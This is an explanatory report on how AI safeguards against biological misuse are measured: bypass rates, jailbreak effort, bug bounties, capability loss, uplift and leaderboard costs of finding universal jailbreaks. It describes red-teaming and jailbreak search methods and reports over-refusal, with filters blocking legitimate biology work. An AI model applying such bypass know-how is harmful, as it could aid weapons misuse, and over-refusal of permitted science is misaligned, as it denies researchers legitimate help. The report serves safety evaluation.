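# Reporting how easily AI safeguards against biological misuse are bypassed, and how much a bypassed model can help

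## What is being measured: safeguards, bypasses and uplift

Safeguards are the measures AI developers use to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, from training a model to refuse certain requests to closing the accounts of people who keep making them. Getting past a safeguard is called a bypass or jailbreak. Developers and outside testers publish figures on how well safeguards hold. Some figures describe how hard a safeguard is to bypass. Others describe how capable the model is during a bypass and how much it can then help a person. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure either, whether to report the two together, whether other teams can reproduce the figures, or how much detail is safe to publish.

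### Why a general model poses a biological risk

Large language models can answer many biology questions without being trained for weapons work, because they are trained on a very broad body of text, much of it scientific. The best of them beat specialists on many written tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares them with experts with PhDs or similar experience. On open-ended biology questions, the experts scored 38% and the best model scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. The troubleshooting result is more directly relevant to misuse, because people who follow a written protocol run into problems that the protocol does not cover.

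Biologists call information "dual use" when it can serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier (a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous) stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work could help vaccine designers, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not assert that the scientists meant harm. It also reports that tests placed its 2025 models clearly below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

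### The layers between a user and dangerous help

Developers use several imperfect safeguards at once, hoping that they will not all fail together. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the available safeguards and the weakness of each in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

The earliest safeguard is to filter text on weaponisation out of the training data, though much hazardous text is also useful for vaccine work, and a model can sometimes infer what was removed. The next is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of requests to decline and reward it for declining them. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a bypass can still expose that knowledge. Classifiers outside the model then check the conversation, but they block some legitimate science along with the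 dangerous requests.

Other safeguards focus on the user. Account monitoring searches for suspicious patterns across many conversations, although an honest virologist's history can look suspicious too. Access checks limit some abilities to users who have verified their identity, but someone with a stolen identity can get past them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen orders for dangerous sequences, though this is outside the AI developer's control. The Forum noted in July 2025 that the law did not require these companies to screen orders.

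A developer can give different users the same model with different safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic released one model both as Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and run it without the classifiers.

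A published figure therefore applies only to the layers that were active during the test. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave biology tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run software and read data files, and recorded which layer stopped each task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. With the filter switched off, the system would probably have been much more permissive, though the model might have declined some of the tasks that the filter blocked first.

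### Measuring the bypass

A bypass is any way of getting a safeguarded model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Some bypasses work only once, on one request. A universal jailbreak is one bypass that works on most or all of a set of harmful requests, and each study sets its own threshold for "most". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires success on a majority of the target questions in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, requires more than three quarters. Because the thresholds differ, two teams that both report finding no universal jailbreak can have ruled out different things.

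The bypass rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which a bypass succeeds. If testers try 100 harmful requests ten times each and succeed 20 times, each time on a different request, they have bypassed the model on 2% of attempts and 20% of requests. The rate also depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as the answer of a model without safeguards. A grader who accepted any reply other than a refusal would have produced a higher rate from the same transcripts.

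Bypass effort is the expert time, money or number of tries needed to find a working bypass. The UK AI Security Institute reports it in hours of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

Neither the rate nor the effort tells anyone how good the model's answers are. For that, testers measure post-bypass performance, which is how well the model does a task while the bypass is in use. Some bypasses make the task harder for the model as well as hiding it from the safeguards. The resulting drop is the capability loss, or jailbreak tax:

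$$\text{capability loss} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under the bypass}}{\text{normal score}}$$

A model that normally scores 80% but scores 60% under a bypass has dropped 20 percentage points and lost 25% of its capability. Readers can easily confuse the two numbers. For one small model, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average drop of 20.4 points and an average loss of 33.1%.

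### Two invented models

Suppose testers try to bypass the safeguards on two models. They succeed on 2% of attempts against model A, which keeps 95% of its normal ability when bypassed, and on 60% of attempts against model B, which keeps 70%.

Someone who sees only the bypass rates will conclude that A is far safer, without knowing that a successful attacker gets almost the full model. Retained ability alone will lead a reader to prefer B, even though an attacker gets into it at the first or second try. Both percentages also omit how capable each model was before the bypass. If A normally scores 40 out of 100 on a biology test and B scores 90, a bypassed A scores 38 and a bypassed B scores 63. If both normally score 80, the bypassed A scores higher, at 76 to B's 56.

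Multiplying the figures gives the average share of normal ability that an attacker gets per attempt, counting each failure as zero. The product is 1.9% for A and 42% for B, so by this measure B is about 22 times worse. The measure suits an attacker who tries once and gives up, or one who needs a new bypass for every question. It misleads when an attacker can reuse one bypass. The table shows the difference for a project that needs a hundred answers, assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success and that a reusable bypass, once found, always works.

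| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate, per attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Normal ability kept under a bypass | 95% | 70% |
| The two multiplied | 1.9% | 42% |
| Average attempts to the first success | 50 | about 1.7 |
| Attempts for 100 answers, with a new bypass each time | 5,000 | about 167 |
| Attempts for 100 answers, with one reusable bypass | 149 | about 101 |

If an attacker needs a new bypass each time, A takes 30 times as many attempts as B. If the bypass is reusable, A takes about one and a half times as many, and its answers are better if the two models are equally good in normal use. An attacker who learns of the bypass from someone else skips the search entirely. The UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute result is an example, because its expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public.

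Published tests show the same pattern. In red-teaming of an older version of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. That is a tiny bypass rate, but four of the 13 let the model answer all eight test questions at half the detail of a model without safeguards. The testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find one.

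The low rate still provides some protection. Fifty failed attempts give account monitoring fifty chances to detect the attacker, and a developer who discovers a universal jailbreak can often block it. But these protections lengthen the search for a jailbreak or shorten the time it can be reused, and neither a bypass rate nor a product of two percentages measures these effects.

### Three measurements of ability

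Reports on biological risk often describe a model as "capable" without making clear which of three tests lies behind the word.

One test uses a safeguards-off variant, a version of the model without refusals and filters, to find out what the model can do. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only", and used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign, a task that the fully trained model refused. Sometimes testers remove only part of the protection. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the provider's biological content filter disabled, and the models exceeded all the expert scores on its written tests. A result like this shows how serious a safeguard failure could be, but not how likely one is. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* also points out that a model whose safeguards have never been tested can look safe merely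 because its ability is low.

Another test keeps the safeguards on and uses an actual bypass to get the model to do the tasks. The resulting score can be well below the safeguards-off score when the bypass degrades the model's answers. It also differs from compliance, because a bypassed model may agree to help and then give a wrong answer. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its compliance figures do not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

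The remaining measurement is of people. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, usually internet search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. If people without the model cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. They also recommend testing the model on its own, to separate real collaboration from cases where a person just passes on the model's output. Red-teaming cannot measure this ratio, because it usually stops when harmful content appears and rarely checks what the same person could have done with a search engine.

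The three measures can vary independently. A hypothetical model scores 80 on a biology test with its safeguards off and 60 under a bypass. Novices who use the bypassed model complete a related laboratory task 25% of the time, compared with 20% for novices with the internet. The capability loss is 25% (20 points out of 80) and the uplift is 1.25 (25% divided by 20%), and neither number can be calculated from the other.

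Even real uplift results need care with units. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet alone. Odds are successes divided by failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the model group, an uplift ratio of 2.7. The result is also for writing a feasible protocol, which is easier than carrying it out.

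### Over-refusal

A model that refused every biology question would have a bypass rate of zero but would be useless to a biologist. A bypass rate published without a measure of over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, can make a model that is merely unhelpful look well safeguarded. For this reason, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) built the refusal test in *BioTIER* with 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for general users and 144 that it should always answer. The 398 include 149 on dual-use research that they would let a model answer for verified scientists, so whether a model should refuse can depend on who is asking.

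Stricter safeguards are not necessarily better at telling hazardous requests from legitimate ones. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more legitimate tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The most likely explanation is that the filters were reacting to alarming vocabulary, which was more common in the legitimate tasks. Some of those tasks are sensitive enough that a cautious developer might choose to refuse them, so the refusal rate on legitimate tasks measures strictness rather than the number of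 errors.

The share of traffic a classifier flags also depends on which traffic is counted. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest classifiers flag 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with pathogens, so biologists need a separate rate for biology conversations. If one conversation in 2,000 concerned virology, a system that blocked every virology conversation and nothing else would also have a rate of 0.05%.

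Developers do loosen safeguards that block too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that cut biology-related "fallbacks", where the system hands a query to a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Blocked users can also turn to other models. The developer of the platform behind the chikungunya application built a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

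### What to report

There are four main positions on which of these figures developers and testers should publish. Supporters of effort figures want to know the hours, money or attempts a bypass takes, because the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested and the systems differ mainly in how long that took. Supporters of shared tests, such as FAR.AI in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, want testers to run the same attacks under the same conditions on every model. Supporters of paired figures want developers to publish both how easily a bypass succeeds and how well the model performs under it, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends. Sceptics doubt that such figures can prove much about the risk of an actual weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs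 actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that models quickly reach top scores on the public tests and that developers disclose too little about most other tests for anyone to judge their quality.

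## The case for reporting how much effort a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards on every system it has tested, so reporting only that a model can be bypassed doesn't distinguish the best-defended model from the worst. Supporters of effort figures want developers to report how long it takes to find a bypass and how much skill it requires, because both affect whom a safeguard stops. A safeguard that can be defeated with a prompt copied from a web forum stops nobody, while one that takes a specialist a week to bypass stops most people, though not a specialist with a week to spare.

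The Institute also values delay. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so an ability that only a few well-guarded models have today will probably appear later in models without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay the point at which misuse becomes easy, though they cannot prevent this spread. The Institute calls the time before then an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can strengthen other defences. If the purpose of safeguards is to delay misuse, it makes sense to measure them in units of time.

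Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can give a non-expert serious help only if it answers nearly all the questions their project raises, in detail and with reliable accuracy, because a non-expert cannot check the answers for errors. A single answer would not help a novice much, but a universal jailbreak might. Anthropic's tests therefore measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

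### The Institute's times

In the Institute's two best-known tests, both for biological misuse, bypassing the safeguards took ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The UK government announced the difference as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". However, the longer time includes developing a new universal jailbreak, while the shorter one covers only finding and applying a public weakness. If someone had posted a working attack on the later system a week before the test, most of the difference might have disappeared. Real attackers also start from whatever is public, so the difference in effort was real at the time of testing. The two jailbreaks also performed about equally well once found. But two unnamed systems with one attack each are too few to establish a trend.

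Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team took about five hours to bypass one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Bypass times for recent models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributes the differences to how much work each company has put into defending a narrow set of requests. Reporting only "five hours" for the first model would overstate the time needed for the other harms his team tried by a factor of 30. Coverage can be uneven even within a single category of misuse. The Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

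Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. He also used it to argue against the common hope that models would become hard to trick simply by becoming smarter. The Institute took data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models with many kinds of malicious request. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold difference in effort. Nobody can tell from a model's test scores how strong its safeguards are, so someone has to attack each system and publish the results.

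The AI Security Institute's newer published bypass time is for cybersecurity. The technology news site The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 the Institute's testers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Between December 2025 and late October 2026, the Institute's blog announced no second trends report and no newer bypass time for biology, so the public biology times describe models released no later than October 2025.

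### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has measured effort on a larger scale by paying outsiders to attack its systems. For the 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, through the security company HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants received ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and a description of the system's architecture. The bounty offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, but nobody found one in two months.

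Success depended on the content of the model's answers as well as on whether it refused. The researchers first put each question to a version of the model without safeguards and made a marking scheme from the main points of its answers. A grading model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer an attacker obtained. The pass mark was half the unrestricted model's score, as in Anthropic's later tests. Anthropic's bypass figure therefore already reflected the quality of the answers.

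It included that measure only as a pass mark, though, so an answer with 51% of the unrestricted model's detail counted the same as an answer with all of it. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, which required an answer to match the unrestricted model's level of detail. When half the detail was enough, nine of the 113 submitted reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. Under the stricter standard, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six only by combining several reports.

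A more basic weakness was that the scheme rewarded answers for resembling the unrestricted model's, even where that model was wrong, and an answer could gain marks just by being long. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their marks suggest. They concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers.

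The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic reports for this test is the participants' combined effort. The researchers estimated the total from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports, at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate. Divided among 183 active participants, it averages about 26 hours each, or a little over three working days. The test usefully shows that many people tried for a few days and failed, but it does not show that a determined attacker would need 3,000 hours. The Institute's seven hours is the time one expert took to succeed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

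In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of the method to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

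The challenge is good evidence that effort is a better measure than a bypass rate. Shortly before it, Anthropic had tested the same kind of classifiers against 10,000 machine-written attacks and found that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Those percentages alone gave little indication that members of the public would get through within a week, because a fixed set of attacks doesn't adapt to the system as people do.

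A success rate also depends heavily on which attacks are tested. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty, the classifiers held the success rate to 0.5%, but the same prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them.

### Hours or discoveries per query

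For the next generation of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four systems, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it produced an answer that earned at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards.

The oldest of the four designs checks questions and answers separately. The exchange classifier checks each answer together with its question. The two-stage system screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the production system, this first screen is a probe that monitors the guarded model's internal activity.

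| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
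| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 30 hours, for the only one |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of the unrestricted model. Cunningham and colleagues use the discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, as their main measure. The campaigns differed in size, and longer campaigns tend to uncover more vulnerabilities.

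The systems rank differently depending on the measure. The exchange and two-stage systems have almost identical discovery rates, but the exchange system did better on average discovery time. The production system has the best discovery rate and the longest wait before a first high-risk vulnerability, but its single discovery, at 30 hours, came slightly sooner than the two-stage system's average. A developer who could choose among these measures after the test could make any of the three newer systems look better than at least one of the others.

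The counts are also very small. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If every query had the same independent chance of success, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Before the two-stage and production tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the rewards for more universal attacks. Most of these changes should have made attacks easier to find, which strengthens the evidence that the newer systems are harder to bypass. The production system is probably stronger than the last generation, but one discovery against 13 are too few to establish by how much.

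### From hours to delay

None of these figures tells a developer whether a model is safe enough to release. Someone has to decide beforehand how much effort is enough, and against whom. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends a process with five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
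2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful output, those that limit who can use the system, and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outside organisations either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification that outsiders can criticise.

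Red-teaming hours are one kind of evidence within this process, but the process sets no passing threshold for them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might set one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example, which the Institute helped to write, concerns an imaginary developer and an attacker who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

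Experts first write a representative set of requests that a malicious user would need to make. Skilled, well-paid red-teamers then try to get answers. Each red-teamer's work produces a curve of the number of requests answered against the hours spent on evasion, with each answer scored from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's). Because constant bans would interrupt the search, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty, based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

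The next step converts the curve into a delay:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker has completed, *Q* is how many they would complete per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the extra time they spend evading safeguards to complete those *r* requests. *p*<sub>pre</sub> is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and *p*<sub>post</sub> is the chance with them. According to the equation, the attacker reaches the same chance of success with safeguards as without, but *E(r)* later.

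The curve is more informative than a single time because the same bypass time, such as ten hours, can mean very different delays. Suppose a hypothetical novice needs 60 answers and would get two a day from an unguarded model, taking 30 days in total. If one universal jailbreak takes ten hours to find and then works on every question, the safeguards add about a day and a quarter, at eight hours of work a day. If every answer needs its own ten-hour search, they add 75 days.

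To turn the delay into risk, the developer also needs to know how long attackers are willing to persist:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The expected number of attempts is *a*, the expected damage from a success is *D*, and *f(t)* describes how attackers vary in the time they will invest. The developer calculates the risk *R* once for a world with the safeguarded model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the risk the release adds. Safeguards reduce this added risk only to the extent that attackers give up before they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) describes the aim as estimating how much safeguards "slow down bad actors".

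Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their attempts. A developer who restored the safeguards or restricted access within a month would have kept the risk below the threshold. They say that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that the calculation is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, several of which come from expert judgement. The model also does not suit threats that need only a few requests or a few days, since the developer would have no time to react. Even so, to use the model, a developer has to write down assumptions that a figure such as "seven hours" leaves out.

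### Is ten hours a lot?

The obvious objection is that these times are short. A group prepared to work 1,000 hours on a biological weapon will not abandon the project because a jailbreak adds ten hours, or 1%, to the work.

The objection is stronger now because developers worry about more capable attackers than the novice in the example safety case. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". When Anthropic explained why it released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. One state employee could do 1,000 hours of searching in about half a year.

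Defenders of effort figures can answer that a search takes more than time, because the attacker also has to send queries that the developer can see. In the production test, about 198,000 queries led to one high-risk vulnerability. Bounty participants had permission to send them, but a real attacker's queries would keep getting flagged. Anthropic has classifiers that block answers immediately, and it runs more powerful ones afterwards to look for attempted jailbreaks. If the attacker's accounts keep getting banned, ten hours of searching could take weeks, depending on how quickly the developer notices and how easily the attacker can open another account. This is a good reason to publish effort figures with the time penalty for bans that Clymer and colleagues propose.

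Developers can also repair a weakness after someone finds it. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds a mitigation and tests again. Such repairs are the main answer to the problem of sharing, in which one person finds a jailbreak and everyone else can use it without searching. A jailbreak that circulates widely enough to reach novices will often reach the developer too. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also pays for reports and buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

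But developers can only repair a bypass they know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) accept that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Outsiders may also be unable to confirm that a repair worked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour cyber jailbreak, but the Institute could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder. The reply fails completely for open-weight models, because users run their own copies, which the developer can neither monitor nor repair.

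OpenAI also argues that one bypass may not be enough, because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and its safeguards put barriers all along the chain. Sharma and colleagues made a simple model of this idea, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the success rate of their best bounty participant. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, assuming that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption by design, so the argument supports measuring how hard universal jailbreaks are to find but gives little reassurance once someone has found one.

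### Whose hours?

A more awkward problem is that effort figures depend on who does the work. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its expert took. Bounties can instead overstate the effort needed, because the best attackers may not take part. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

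That footnote limits what anyone can infer from a long search that finds nothing. If every hour of attack had the same chance of success, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak would be strong evidence that finding one takes more than about 580 hours on average, because with a shorter average, a search that long would fail less than 5% of the time. But an hour from a specialist with good software is more likely to succeed than an hour from a newcomer, so adding newcomers makes the total look more impressive without making the test much harder.

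Automation makes an hour of effort even harder to interpret. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, so a human hour at the Institute can include a lot of machine work. In February 2026 the Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. OpenAI reports its effort in computing time, saying it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. Like Anthropic's 3,000 hours, this figure measures how much searching took place, not how much a successful attacker would need.

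Davies observes that whenever defenders make progress, his team builds more sophisticated attacks. If a bypass took seven hours in both 2025 and 2026, safeguards could still have improved greatly, because the attackers' tools could have improved just as much. Times are comparable only when the testers, their tools, the publicly known attacks and the pass mark are similar. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* converts effort into money, which puts human and machine work on one scale, but comparisons still require those conditions to be similar.

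Anthropic's more recent proposals treat effort as only part of what developers should report. Quartz (2026) reports that the company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a severity scale for jailbreaks, after an incident involving Fable 5. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that gain is, how easy it is to weaponize, and how easy it is to discover. The effort needed to find a jailbreak relates most directly to the last score.

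## The case for shared tests run on every model

Readers can fairly compare bypass figures only when the testers, tools and pass marks are similar. The simplest way to arrange that is for one team to run the same test on every model. Developers' own figures rarely allow a fair comparison because, as FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose one developer cuts its bypass rate from 40% to 20% while a rival cuts its own from 4% to 3%. The first developer can report the larger improvement but still has much weaker safeguards, assuming both companies used the same requests and the same grader.

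Some developers also disclose far more than others. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of four developers' statements about biology, credited OpenAI and Anthropic with decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI said it had deployed filters but didn't explain what they did or how well they worked.

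Publishing numbers is not enough if each company writes its own test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0% on xAI's own set of harmful requests, and 1% to 2% when users add a jailbreak. Marshall and colleagues gave Grok 4.20 their own hazardous biology prompts without any jailbreak, and it answered about 20% of them in May 2026 and 32% in July. Both results can be correct, because each team chose its own requests and scoring rule. But a reader who saw only xAI's card would have no reason to expect the rates that Marshall and colleagues found.

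Comparing models matters because an attacker refused by one can try another, so the public's protection depends heavily on whichever capable model within reach has the weakest safeguards. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a person collects from several models what no single one would supply. A developer cannot detect this by testing only its own products.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

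FAR.AI ran its test in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technically specific, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful in intent. The four main models rated almost all of the requests harmful when asked to classify them. The test therefore measures whether an attack can overcome a model's refusal, and largely avoids disputes about what a model should refuse.

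The team made the attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. The blocks can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team used a sample of these combinations, or variants. Software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. All the variants are fixed in advance and do not adapt to the model's responses.

To limit the number of runs, the researchers first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half, and then tested those that passed on all 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of a domain's requests. The early rounds probably discarded few effective variants. If requests are independent, a variant that works 75%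 of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the eight-request round.

The table gives the results of the random search. A jailbreak enters the overall count if it is universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, any domain | Cost to find one, any domain | Universal jailbreaks, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
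| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

The red-teamer's variants also found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the other two models, they found several times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search did.

### From a count to a cost

Each headline cost is the amount the researchers spent on queries to a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies that they spent about $3,650. The same calculation implies a total of about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

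An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to an attacker who tries variants one at a time:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{queries per variant} \times \text{variants tried} \times \text{redundancy}$$

This attacker screens each variant on eight requests. Only variants that work on at least half get a full test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful variants are very similar, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ideas.

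Suppose ten of 1,000 variants are universal, 5% pass the screen, and a query costs five cents. The attacker tries an average of 100 variants to find a universal one. Screening a variant takes 8 queries, and the 5% that pass take 95 more, for an average of 12.75 queries per variant. The search then costs about $64, or about $128 if the ten universal variants resemble each other enough to double the cost.

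The estimated cost depends heavily on the method. For cyber, the estimate for Grok 4.5 is $24 using the simple average and $206 for the one-at-a-time attacker. Neither figure includes the labour of building the toolkit or the cost of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI presents the dollar amounts as a way to compare models, and changing the assumptions in its calculations did not change the order of the models.

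When the researchers find no jailbreak, they cannot divide by the number of successes, so they use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If three in every 1,000 possible variants worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working variant only about 5% of the time. After a sample of 1,000 with no successes, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 work, which means an attacker would need to try more than 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one variant gives the likely minimum cost of a search. The test can't set a maximum, because the same result would be unsurprising if only one variant in a million worked, or none at all.

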